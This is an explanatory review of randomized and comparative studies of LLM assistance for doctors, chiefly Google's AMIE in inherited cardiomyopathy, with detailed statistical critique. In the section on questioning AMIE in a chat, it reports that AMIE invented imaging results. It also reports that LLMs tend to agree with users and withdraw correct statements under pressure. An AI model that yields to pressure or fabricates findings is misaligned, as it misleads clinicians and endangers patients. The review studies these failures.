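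The graders found a clinically significant error in 20.6% of AMIE's answers (42 of 204) and 10.8% of the cardiologists' (22 of 204), a difference of 9.8 points with a 90% interval from 4.4 to 15.2. AMIE's rate was nearly double the cardiologists', though O'Sullivan and colleagues call the increase modest. Unneeded or incorrect content appeared in 29.4% of AMIE's answers and 15.2% of the cardiologists'. AMIE omitted important content slightly less often (16.7% of answers compared with 21.6%), but that difference could be due to chance.

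### Omissions and unnecessary care

The graders' comments suggest that AMIE and the cardiologists tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes. Of the cardiologists' clinically significant errors that the graders described, 92% were omissions, in which they missed a diagnosis, overlooked an abnormal scan finding, or failed to recommend a needed test or family screening. Omissions made up 35.5% of AMIE's described errors, while 64.9% concerned care that the patient may not have needed. Most of this was additional or repeated noninvasive testing, but 9.1% of AMIE's described errors involved invasive procedures, such as passing catheters into the heart to study its rhythm.

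These shares come from few cases, since the graders commented on errors in about 37 of AMIE's answers and 15 of the cardiologists'. If the errors they didn't comment on were similar, the totals would break down roughly as follows.

| Type of error | AMIE | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.355 × 42 ≈ 15 | 0.92 × 22 ≈ 20 |
| Unnecessary care | 0.649 × 42 ≈ 27 | 0.08 × 22 ≈ 2 |

By this estimate, AMIE made only about five fewer serious omissions than the cardiologists, but about 25 more serious errors in which it recommended unnecessary care.

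In NOHARM, by contrast, most of the models' severe errors were omissions. The two studies used different cases and defined serious errors differently, and the Stanford form included a direct question about what further tests would help, which encourages a long list.

O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error could cancel out. They compare AMIE to a sensitive first test that picks up many possibilities and the cardiologist to a specific second test that rules out the wrong ones. This is plausible for some of AMIE's errors. For example, it recommended another Holter monitor for a patient who had already had one, and discussed pregnancy with a 50-year-old. A general cardiologist could easily cross out either suggestion.

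Other errors would be much harder for a generalist to catch, because catching them takes some of the subspecialist knowledge that AMIE was supposed to supply. It sometimes mistook carrying a gene variant for having the disease, misread variants of uncertain significance, and gave too much weight to a negative genetic test in a patient with strong signs of disease. It also suggested mavacamten, a drug that weakens the heart's contraction, for patients without a confirmed diagnosis. These examples come from a summary of the comments, so they don't show how common each error was. Another Google model wrote the summary, and a subspecialist checked it.

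### The 69-year-old patient

The patient whose echocardiogram report reached AMIE with much of its detail missing also wore a heart monitor for twelve and a half days. According to the text, the monitor recorded 36 bursts of fast rhythm from the upper chambers, the longest 11 beats and the fastest 197 beats per minute. It recorded no wide-complex tachycardia, a fast rhythm that often comes from the ventricles and can be dangerous. The main findings on the echocardiogram were the mildly thickened septum, the swinging valve cords and the gradient of 24 mmHg.

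The cardiologist's overall impression was one line: "Hyperdynamic LV function with some LVOT obstruction with Valsalva." This means that the left ventricle pumped vigorously and something partly blocked its outflow when the patient strained. The cardiologist answered that the patient had no genetic heart disease and needed no referral, and left the thickened septum and the valve cords out of the impression. Together with the obstruction, those findings point toward hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

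AMIE named obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy as the most likely diagnosis based on these findings and recommended a specialist center. It also suggested a blood test for each of two alternatives that can thicken the heart, amyloidosis and Fabry disease (an inherited enzyme deficiency). Its other suggestions included genetic testing, a cardiac MRI and an exercise test. Its management plan covered drugs, surgery for severe symptoms, an assessment of the risk of sudden death, and an ECG and echocardiogram for close relatives.

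AMIE got the main decision right, but its answer had flaws. It used the word "obstructive", which went beyond the written evidence because a gradient of 24 mmHg is below the usual threshold of 30 for obstruction. This matters because AMIE mentioned mavacamten as an option for obstructive disease. It also counted the bursts of fast rhythm as evidence for the diagnosis, although such short bursts are common in older people.

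The researchers also had AMIE generate a sample conversation with a cardiologist about this patient. A subspecialist agreed with the diagnosis, the next tests and the referral, but noted that AMIE had not mentioned the risk of sudden death or whether the patient needed a defibrillator in the conversation. AMIE's written answer had covered both.

O'Sullivan and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how AMIE could help, and it is not typical. Across all 204 patients, the graders preferred the cardiologist's referral decision about as often as AMIE's.

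### What changed when cardiologists saw AMIE's answers

When the cardiologists returned to the cases after two months and saw AMIE's answers, they changed 195 of their 204 assessments. The graders preferred the revised version for 130 patients (63.7%) and the original for 7 (3.4%), and called the rest a tie.

After the clinicians saw AMIE's answer, their management plans improved most. The graders preferred the revised plan in 55.8% of cases and the original in 1.5%. Revised plans mentioned newer drugs for rare diseases, further risk factors for sudden death, and screening for relatives. The graders preferred the revised diagnosis in 22.0% of cases, but the revised decision about referral to a subspecialist in only 2.9% (6 patients) and the revised judgment about genetic disease in 2.5% (5 patients).

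Many of the changes were small. Because the graders compared each answer with its revised version, one added sentence about family screening could decide which they preferred. That sentence may matter a great deal to a patient's children, but it counts the same in the percentage as a trivial improvement. O'Sullivan and colleagues infer that the cardiologists took AMIE's useful suggestions and disregarded its errors. However, they don't report how often the revised answers contained clinically significant errors, so it is unclear how many of AMIE's 42 serious errors the cardiologists adopted.

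The comparison also cannot separate AMIE's effect from the effect of rereading the case, because the cardiologists never took a second look without AMIE's answer. Suppose rereading alone would have produced a better answer for 25% of patients and a worse one for 5%, a net gain of 20 percentage points. AMIE's answer would then account for roughly 40 points of the observed net gain of 60.3. If rereading had no effect, AMIE might account for the whole gain.

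Research on second looks gives no firm figure for this calculation. AHRQ PSNet's *Think twice* (2020) summarizes a Swiss study in which internal medicine physicians diagnosed cases significantly more accurately after going back to reflect on them. But in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and their changes were as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. Experienced cardiologists are probably more like the physicians than the students. However, both studies measured diagnosis, while the largest gains with AMIE were in management.

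The content of the revisions suggests that much of the improvement came from AMIE. A cardiologist who doesn't know about a new drug for a rare disease won't think of it just by rereading an echocardiogram report. Adding family screening is more ambiguous evidence, since a cardiologist may have known about it and left it out the first time.

Sevgi and colleagues warn of this second possibility, which they call a documentation effect. Busy clinicians often write down only the next step, and seeing a complete plan may prompt them to record things they already intended to do. The revised plan can then look better even if the patient's care would be the same. In their study, nine ophthalmologists answered written cases and then revised their answers after seeing AMIE's. Their first-choice diagnoses, checked against an answer key, improved only from 83.7% correct to about 87%. That study had no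 control group either.

The two-month break did not solve the problem, because the cardiologists then received their first assessments back. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan describe the break as a reset, meant to keep those assessments from influencing the cardiologists too much. Stanford's later randomized trial, listed in CenterWatch's *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients* (2025), included a control group without AI help.

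### Limitations and funding

O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the written reports could have misled both AMIE and the cardiologists. The lack of a history and physical examination may have handicapped the cardiologists more than AMIE, because they normally have both and AMIE was strongest at suggesting what else to ask the patient. The cardiologists also saw a fixed answer from AMIE and could not ask follow-up questions. A conversation might help them find a weak argument, or might make a wrong answer more persuasive.

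Because other doctors, usually general cardiologists, had already selected these patients for referral, about 69% (140 of 204) had one of the inherited or potentially inherited conditions. The researchers warn that false alarms could be more common in a general cardiology clinic, where far fewer patients have these diseases.

A calculation with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a system recommends referral for 90% of patients with an inherited disease and 30% of those without one. Among 1,000 patients like those at Stanford, it would refer 621 of the 690 with a disease and 93 of the 310 without, so 87% of its referrals would be correct. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 5% have an inherited disease, it would refer 45 of the 50 with a disease and 285 of the 950 without, so only about 14% of its referrals would be correct and subspecialists would spend most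 of their time on patients who did not need them.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed many of its authors, who may own Alphabet stock. O'Sullivan, a joint first author from Stanford, had also consulted for Google AI on other work. Blinding limits the influence of these interests on the grading, but not on the choice of method, comparison group or illustrative cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the results do not support letting such a system work on its own. Google has since built a version of AMIE that manages diseases over several visits, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* also does not call it ready for clinical care.

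The researchers released the test reports of all 204 patients as an open dataset, without identifying details. Other teams can give the same reports to newer models, but they would need subspecialists to grade the answers. They cannot rerun AMIE, because Google has not released its code or weights. The reports have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would make a high score harder to interpret.

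## The randomized trial of AMIE with general cardiologists

In January 2025, Stanford began a randomized trial of AMIE with a control group, which the earlier 204-case study had lacked. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited cardiomyopathy. Two cardiologists assessed each patient separately, one with AMIE and one without. Subspecialists then compared the two answers without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They preferred the assisted answers more often and found fewer serious errors in them.

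Few comparable trials exist. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, searched for randomized trials up to April 2026 and found 31, of which only the AMIE trial tested an LLM. Such trials are also scarce in the rest of medicine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 LLM studies, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials with real-world data.

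### Design and registration

The patients had all been referred to Stanford's clinic for inherited cardiomyopathies. According to the trial's registration, as the listing site ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces it, the cardiologists without AMIE could use their usual resources, such as the reference works UpToDate and DynaMed, but not an LLM. The subspecialists graded the answers with a standard form that ten experts had helped develop. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model than the version of PaLM 2 used in the earlier study.

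The main doubt about the earlier study was that cardiologists revised their own answers after seeing AMIE's, so taking a second look could have explained any improvement. This design removes that doubt because neither cardiologist had assessed the case before. Both groups also assessed the same patients, so neither had easier cases.

Syfrah (2025), which also reproduces the trial's registration, gives a start date of January 10, 2025, but the researchers did not submit the registration until April 11. Late registration is a concern because researchers could choose their main outcome after seeing some of the data. The risk seems small, since the registered primary outcome, the subspecialists' preference, was also a central measure in the earlier study.

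The only other registered outcome is the cardiologists' own view of the LLM. Errors and missing content were not registered, although they are the most relevant to safety. The team probably planned to record both, since the earlier grading form included them, but they deserve somewhat less weight than an outcome the researchers publicly committed to in advance.

The researchers aimed for 12 cardiologists and ended up with nine. Decentrialz, another site that lists the trial, names Google as a collaborating sponsor.

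### Results

Prahlada N.B., a surgeon, gives the fullest independent account of the results in a summary on the Kent Hospitals website. The table shows his percentages and the numbers of cases they imply. The P value is the probability, if AMIE had no effect, of a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Result for 107 patients | With AMIE | Without AMIE | Reported P |
|---|---|---|---|
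| Subspecialists preferred this answer | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) | 0.02 |
| Answer had a clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) | 0.033 |
| Answer lacked important content | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) | 0.0021 |

For the other 22 patients, the subspecialists presumably had no preference.

Across 107 patients, 12 fewer answers (11.2 percentage points) contained a clinically significant error when cardiologists used AMIE, or about one fewer for every nine patients. The difference in missing content was larger, with 21 fewer answers omitting something, or about one for every five patients.

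Much of the reduction in errors may have come from fewer omissions. In the earlier study, 92% of the general cardiologists' serious errors that graders described were omissions. If the same was true here, about 24 of the 26 errors without AMIE were omissions. Missing content fell by slightly more than half with AMIE. If serious omissions fell by the same proportion, about 11 would remain. Adding the 2 other errors gives 13, close to the 14 that the subspecialists found.

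Kent Hospitals also reports that the largest gains were in management plans rather than in diagnosis or triage, the same pattern the earlier study found. The researchers had hoped that LLMs would help generalists both manage complex patients and decide whom to refer, but AMIE seems to have helped mainly with management.

If AMIE works largely by reminding cardiologists of things they would otherwise omit, a printed checklist covering items such as family screening, the risk of sudden death and genetic testing might achieve some of the same benefit at almost no cost. The trial had no checklist group, so it can't show how much AMIE adds beyond a checklist. A checklist would not help much with an unusual patient whose needs nobody had anticipated.

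### How strong the evidence is

The subspecialists' preference is the hardest result to assess. AMIE's lead was 50 − 35 = 15 patients, or 14.0 percentage points. Since each patient produced one verdict (assisted, unassisted or neither), the standard error of the lead is approximately

√[(0.467 + 0.327 − 0.140²) / 107] ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 14.0, from −2.7 to 30.7 points. It includes zero, and the P value is about 0.10. The same formula nearly reproduces the interval that O'Sullivan and colleagues published for AMIE's overall lead in the 204-case study, so the formula suits this kind of data.

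Yet Kent Hospitals gives a P value of 0.02, and Ong and colleagues list the preference as significant. A one-sided test, which checks only whether AMIE helps, would halve the P value to 0.05, still above 0.02. The researchers may have used a statistical model that uses more information than the totals. Kent Hospitals does not explain the test, so it is safer to treat the preference as moderate evidence that AMIE helps than as proof.

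The reduction in errors is also statistically fragile. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 21.6 percentage points. At the lower end, AMIE would prevent one flawed assessment per 114 patients, and at the upper end, one per five. If the subspecialists had found an error in one more assisted answer, the P value from this simple calculation would have risen to about 0.054, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Experts often disagree about what counts as a significant error, so one verdict could easily have been different.

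The number of questions also affects which results count as significant. In the earlier study, the graders answered five yes/no questions about every answer. If they answered the same five here, the strictest common correction would lower the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.05/5 = 0.01. The result for missing content would still be significant, but the result for errors would not.

### Nine cardiologists and 214 answers

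All of these calculations ignore that only nine cardiologists wrote the 214 answers, about 24 each. Answers by the same doctor tend to be similar. A cardiologist who forgets family screening will probably forget it for many patients, so 24 answers from one cardiologist reveal less about cardiologists in general than one answer from each of 24 cardiologists.

The design effect, the factor that shrinks the effective sample in a cluster-randomized trial, applies here too:

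1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per doctor in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers by the same doctor. Suppose each cardiologist wrote about 12 answers with AMIE and 12 without it, and ρ was 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, or about 1.5. The 107 answers in each group would then be worth about 69 independent ones, and the confidence intervals would be wider by a factor of √1.55, or 1.24.

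However, it is unclear whether the cardiologists worked both with and without AMIE. The registration describes a "parallel" design, which usually means that each participant stays in one group. In that case, m would be about 24 and the design effect 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. The trial would also compare four or five cardiologists with the other four or five, so one unusually careful doctor could noticeably change the result.

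The table shows how these assumptions affect the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions, in percentage points.

| Assumption | Reduction in errors | Reduction in missing content |
|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | 0.9 to 21.6 | 7.9 to 31.3 |
| 12 answers per doctor in each group, ρ = 0.05 | −1.7 to 24.1 | 5.1 to 34.2 |
| 24 answers per doctor, all in one group, ρ = 0.05 | −3.9 to 26.4 | 2.5 to 36.8 |

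The result for errors holds only if the answers are almost independent. With 12 answers per doctor in each group, a correlation of about 0.016 is enough to make the interval include zero. For missing content, the correlation would have to reach about 0.17. However, intervals based on so few doctors should be somewhat wider than these, and with the usual correction for small numbers, the interval for missing content in the last row would just include zero.

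The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the true value could be higher or lower. The middle row may also overstate the uncertainty. If every cardiologist worked in both groups, a careless one would have made both groups look worse, and that effect would mostly cancel out when the groups were compared. The remaining uncertainty would come from differences in how much each cardiologist benefits from AMIE. Comparing the two answers for each patient could also make the estimate more precise, because some patients are harder to assess than others.

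If the cardiologists switched between groups, the trial may have underestimated AMIE's effect. A cardiologist who learned from AMIE to recommend family screening might then have recommended it for patients they assessed without AMIE.

Kent Hospitals doesn't mention how the analysis handled clustering. The registration contains no statistical plan, but the researchers promised there to release their analysis code within six months of finishing the study, which would let others check.

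Other studies of LLMs show two ways to deal with the problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 physicians completed 244 cases, with a median of five each. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, which can allow for differences between doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 responses, and some analyses grouped them by physician.

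Recruiting more doctors also reduces the design effect, which is only 1.2 with five answers per doctor and a correlation (ρ) of 0.05. Adding cases per doctor helps much less, because the effective sample in each group can't exceed the number of doctors divided by ρ, however many cases each doctor assesses. For nine cardiologists who all worked in both groups, that limit is 9/0.05, or 180 independent answers.

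### Comparison with the 204-case study

The cardiologists without AMIE did much worse in the trial than their counterparts in the earlier study. The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unassisted answers, compared with 10.8% in the earlier study, and missing content in 37.4%, compared with 21.6%. Even the assisted answers in the trial had a slightly higher error rate (13.1%) than the unassisted answers in the earlier study.

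The two studies involved different cardiologists and may have differed in how hard the cases were and how strict the graders were, so comparing them does not show that AMIE made cardiologists worse. The comparison within the trial is more reliable because the same blinded assessment applied to both groups.

The reduction of one flawed assessment per nine patients is less likely to hold elsewhere, because it depends on how often unassisted cardiologists make errors. AMIE cut the error rate to 54% of the unassisted rate (14/26). If it did the same for cardiologists with an error rate of 10.8%, their rate would fall by about 5 percentage points, or one fewer flawed assessment per 20 patients.

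Subspecialists preferred assessments made with AMIE by 14.0 points in the trial, a much smaller lead than the 60.3 points by which they preferred cardiologists' revised answers to the originals in the earlier study. Part of the gap probably reflects the earlier study's lack of a control group, but the two comparisons also measure different things. The earlier study compared two versions of the same cardiologist's answer, so subspecialists would almost certainly prefer the revised version if it added even one useful sentence. In the trial, different cardiologists assessed each patient, and AMIE's help may have had to make up for the unassisted cardiologist being better.

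### Blinding and the cardiologists' own reports

The subspecialists did not know which answers came from cardiologists with AMIE, but they may have been able to guess. LLMs tend to write long, orderly answers, and a cardiologist who copied AMIE's wording would have kept that style. The subspecialists might then have favored the assisted answer because they like LLM writing, or looked harder for errors because they distrust it.

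Researchers can hide the style by rewriting every answer, although this can change the content. In a later study of AMIE with patients at a primary care clinic, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), raters checked 60 rewritten texts, half from AMIE and half from doctors, and flagged three clinically significant changes.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE helped their assessment in 57% of cases, or about 61 patients, and saved time in 50.5%, or about 54. Kent Hospitals gives no measured times, and a doctor can easily misjudge how long a case would have taken without help. The group with AMIE also knew that they were testing it. The cardiologists did not report any help in more than 40% of cases, which suggests that AMIE was often of no noticeable use.

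They also reported some of AMIE's failures. Kaufman Hall's *Cardiologists' views on AI-assisted clinical decision support* reports clinically significant omissions in nearly 8% of cases, apparently meaning omissions that the cardiologists noticed in AMIE's output. The true figure could be higher, because a general cardiologist may not know what a subspecialist would have included. The subspecialists found missing content in 17.8% of the assisted answers, but that percentage doesn't measure AMIE's omissions either, because a cardiologist may have left out something AMIE had recommended.

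### From written assessments to patients

The trial provides reasonably good evidence that access to AMIE made these cardiologists' written assessments more complete, and weaker evidence that it reduced serious errors. Nobody used these assessments to treat patients. A better written plan improves care only if the cardiologist would follow it in practice, the patient agrees to it, and the tests and treatments are available.

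Randomization does not remove the documentation effect that Sevgi and colleagues described, in which doctors write down steps they already intended to take. This effect would make the assisted answers look better in a randomized trial too. If a third of the 21 additional complete answers contained only steps that the cardiologist would have taken anyway, the real improvement would be 14 answers, or 13 percentage points instead of 19.6. To measure the real improvement, researchers would have to track what doctors actually order. Even trials of other kinds of AI for heart disease rarely focus on patient outcomes. Only three of the 31 trials that Ong and colleagues found had a primary outcome such as death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease.

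The patients also came from a single US center, and other doctors had already suspected that they had an inherited disease. As in the earlier study, AMIE could therefore prompt more unnecessary tests in an ordinary cardiology clinic, where most patients have no such disease.

Unnecessary care was AMIE's main weakness in the earlier study, accounting for about two-thirds of its described errors. Kent Hospitals and Kaufman Hall do not report how much unnecessary care the assisted answers contained in the trial. Clinically significant errors fell overall, so if they again included unnecessary care, any increase in serious unnecessary care must have been smaller than the reduction in other serious errors. Minor unnecessary tests would not appear in that total, but they can still cost money and worry patients.

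The cardiologists also worked from prepared text in English, so the trial can't show how well AMIE would work with reports in other languages.

The trial lacked comparisons that a hospital would need to choose a tool. No group's answers came from AMIE alone, so the trial can't show whether the cardiologists improved on its advice or sometimes made it worse. The control group could not use any LLM, so the trial also can't show whether AMIE is better than the general-purpose models and clinical tools that many doctors can already use. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also several generations behind Google's current models.

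### Questioning AMIE in a chat

In the earlier study, the cardiologists could not reply to AMIE's answer. In the trial, they could question AMIE about it.

Kent Hospitals reports that AMIE produced some clinically significant hallucinations, including invented imaging results, but often corrected itself when the cardiologists questioned them. Questioning works well for invented scan results because the cardiologist can ask where the result appears, and both AMIE and the cardiologist can check the case material. If the case contains no MRI report, any MRI result AMIE describes is invented.

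Errors of interpretation are harder to resolve. If AMIE treats a genetic variant of uncertain significance as the cause of the disease, finding the variant in the report doesn't show that the interpretation is right. The cardiologist needs to know what the classification means, or at least to suspect that something is wrong. A conversation with AMIE can help test that suspicion but may not prompt it.

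It also matters how often the model withdraws correct statements under pressure. LLMs tend to agree with their users, as the dental radiology study of sycophancy found when researchers suggested wrong diagnoses. A cardiologist might challenge 100 statements, 10 of which are wrong. If the model withdraws 8 of the wrong statements and 18 (20%) of the 90 correct ones, only 8 of its 26 withdrawals (31%) correct an error. If it withdraws just 5% of the correct statements, the share rises to about 64%. Kent Hospitals reports only that AMIE often corrected its errors, and doesn't report how often it withdrew correct statements.

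The way a doctor phrases a question could therefore affect the model's answer. Asking "Are you sure?" signals doubt and encourages the model to back down. Asking "Which findings support this, and which argue against it?" doesn't hint at the answer the doctor expects, and it produces specific claims that the doctor can check against the case.

Asking a model for a source carries a risk, because a citation can also make incorrect advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians adopted correct advice more often when a citation supported it (77%, compared with 34% without one), but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Even if a guideline contains the recommendation that a model attributes to it, the guideline may not apply to the patient.

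Omissions are the hardest errors to find by questioning, because there is no statement to challenge. A cardiologist could end every case with the same few questions, such as what to do for the patient's relatives, what could cause sudden death, and which missing test would most change the plan. These questions don't require the cardiologist to notice a gap first, and they might recover some of the content missing from 19 of the assisted answers in the trial. To measure how much the conversation helps, researchers would have to randomize cardiologists to either a fixed answer from AMIE or the same answer with a chat.

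## Other randomized trials on written cases and simulated consultations

The AMIE trial tested one system with nine cardiologists. Other teams have run randomized studies of LLM help in general medicine, kidney disease, rheumatology and radiology. Their results range from no clear benefit to a gain of about 45 percentage points, and most explanations for this spread are still guesses.

### GPT-4 for diagnosis and for management

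The best-known trial found almost no benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 US doctors, mostly in internal medicine, to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate and Google. They had an hour for up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps.

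The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, scores were 2 percentage points higher with GPT-4 (95% CI −4 to 8), so the trial did not show a benefit but could not rule out a modest one. The odds of an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) was also consistent with no difference.

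GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, 16 points above the doctors without it (2 to 30). That score comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the researchers had refined their prompt, while the doctors who used GPT-4 wrote their own. The scoring may also have favored the model. Up to 12 of the 19 points were given for listing findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A doctor who recognized the disease but wrote little could therefore score lower than a model that completed every part of the answer.

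Largely the same team tested whether GPT-4 helps physicians decide what to do for a patient, a choice that often has no single right answer. The best plan for a suspicious lung nodule, for instance, depends partly on whether the patient is likely to come back for a follow-up scan. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases that revealed information in stages. Both groups again had their usual resources, and one also had GPT-4. The average score was 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

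Some of that gain may come from longer answers, because these tended to score higher and the graders did not deduct points for wrong advice. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain shrank to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Adjusting for the extra two minutes that physicians spent on each case with GPT-4 reduced the gain only to 5.4 points.

A scoring system without penalties would also not reflect the unnecessary tests and treatments that AMIE tended to recommend. But the researchers checked separately for potential harm and found little difference. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

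### A prepared answer from GPT-5 in kidney disease

Apart from the AMIE trial, the closest test of subspecialty advice comes from nephrology (kidney medicine). In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 participants, most of them in France. Three-quarters were in nephrology, and most of the others were in internal medicine. Each participant could complete up to ten difficult cases that combined text with images, and together they completed 556 case evaluations.

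Participants in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, which they could revise after seeing an answer that GPT-5 had already produced. They could not question the model. The control group worked without AI or other sources of information.

Participants included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of evaluations with AI and 37.2% without it (adjusted odds ratio 2.8, 95% CI 1.5 to 5.2). Their first choice was correct in 51.5% of evaluations with AI and 33.0% without it. The researchers detected no difference in benefit between nephrologists and other participants, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

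Before they saw GPT-5's answer, participants in the AI group had the correct diagnosis in their top three 25.4% of the time, well below the control group. They may have been less skilled by chance, or may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help. A study without a control group would have found a gain of 32 percentage points, whereas the randomized comparison found 20.

GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so participants left much of its advice unused. They made far more errors by disregarding GPT-5 than by trusting it. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, they corrected it in only 85 of 178 evaluations. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

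Participants completed fewer than six of the ten cases on average, so the results could partly reflect which participants continued. However, the odds ratio was higher, at 3.9, among those who finished all ten.

### A live copilot in simulated consultations

A written case gives the doctor all the relevant facts, but in a consultation the doctor has to ask for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that works during the conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients answered questions and gave the results of physical examinations and simple bedside tests, but refused requests for scans and laboratory work.

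The trial randomly assigned 140 of the 260 consultations to include the copilot, which transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The copilot ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. In the other 120 consultations, the doctors had no help. They could not use outside references in either group.

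After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% CI 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first choice, the difference was 9.2 points (95% CI −1.0 to 20.1), so it is less clear that the copilot helped doctors rank the right disease first. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the copilot.

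The copilot also generated suggestions during the unassisted consultations but didn't display them, so the researchers could estimate how often doctors followed wrong advice and how often they would have made the same mistake without it. When the leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where it was hidden. The difference of 17.0 percentage points has an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the doctors may have relied on the copilot too much, but this result is not enough to confirm it.

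Each doctor worked both with and without the copilot, and the estimate stayed between 9.2 and 14.3 points when any one doctor was left out of the analysis. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot, but the three adjudicators didn't know which diagnoses came from assisted consultations.

The copilot seemed to help most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often the unassisted doctors got a case wrong. With only about three unassisted consultations per case, that method can produce such a pattern by itself.

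Suppose every case were equally hard, and the copilot raised doctors' accuracy from 65% to 75% on every case. All three unassisted doctors would be right on about 27% of the cases (0.65³). Those cases would look easy, and the copilot would seem to lower accuracy on them from 100% to 75%. All three would be wrong on about 4% of the cases (0.35³), where the copilot would seem to raise accuracy from 0% to 75%.

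The same problem affects the finding that weaker doctors gained more, because the researchers judged doctors' ability from the same unassisted consultations. Cusacovich and colleagues present both patterns only as hypotheses for later studies.

### Larger gains in other countries and among students

Among trials with doctors, one in Pakistan found the largest gain. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed up to six cases each, half of the group with an LLM and half with conventional resources only. The average score was 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2).

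All the doctors had first completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI tools and recognize their mistakes, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore that led the study. The model, GPT-4o, scored another 11.5 points higher on its own. The doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which the study's leader, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, attributes to warning signs and context that the model missed.

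A larger trial tested GPT-4o with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands on simulated primary care cases. The control group had no AI. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports the overall gains, and *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning* breaks them down by step. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Country | Overall | Diagnosis | Investigation | Management |
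|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 18.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 27.3 |
| Indonesia | 10.7 | 7.9 | 10.7 | 15.7 |
| Netherlands | 7.2 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

All of these gains were statistically significant except the one for diagnosis in the Netherlands (−1.6 to 4.4). GPT-4o narrowed the gap in scores between Kenya and the Netherlands, but the cases were invented. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested LLM assistance with real patients in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

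Medical students have gained even more than doctors. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 students in Germany on three cases. Those with GPT-4o made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those with only books and websites (odds ratio 7.0, 95% CI 3.8 to 14.4). The students with GPT-4o also did slightly better than GPT-4o alone, which was correct 71.6% of the time.

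However, the students with GPT-4o answered each case on their own first and then revised, while the control group answered once. The GPT-4o group spent 505 seconds on average, compared with 287 in the control group. Randomization made the students in the two groups similar, but it can't separate the effect of the model's advice from the effects of the extra time and the chance to revise.

The benefit also depended heavily on the case. None of the control students recognized granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, but 85.3% of the students with GPT-4o did. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile arthritis instead, and the share of students with the right answer fell from 73.5% before they consulted it to 52.9% afterward.

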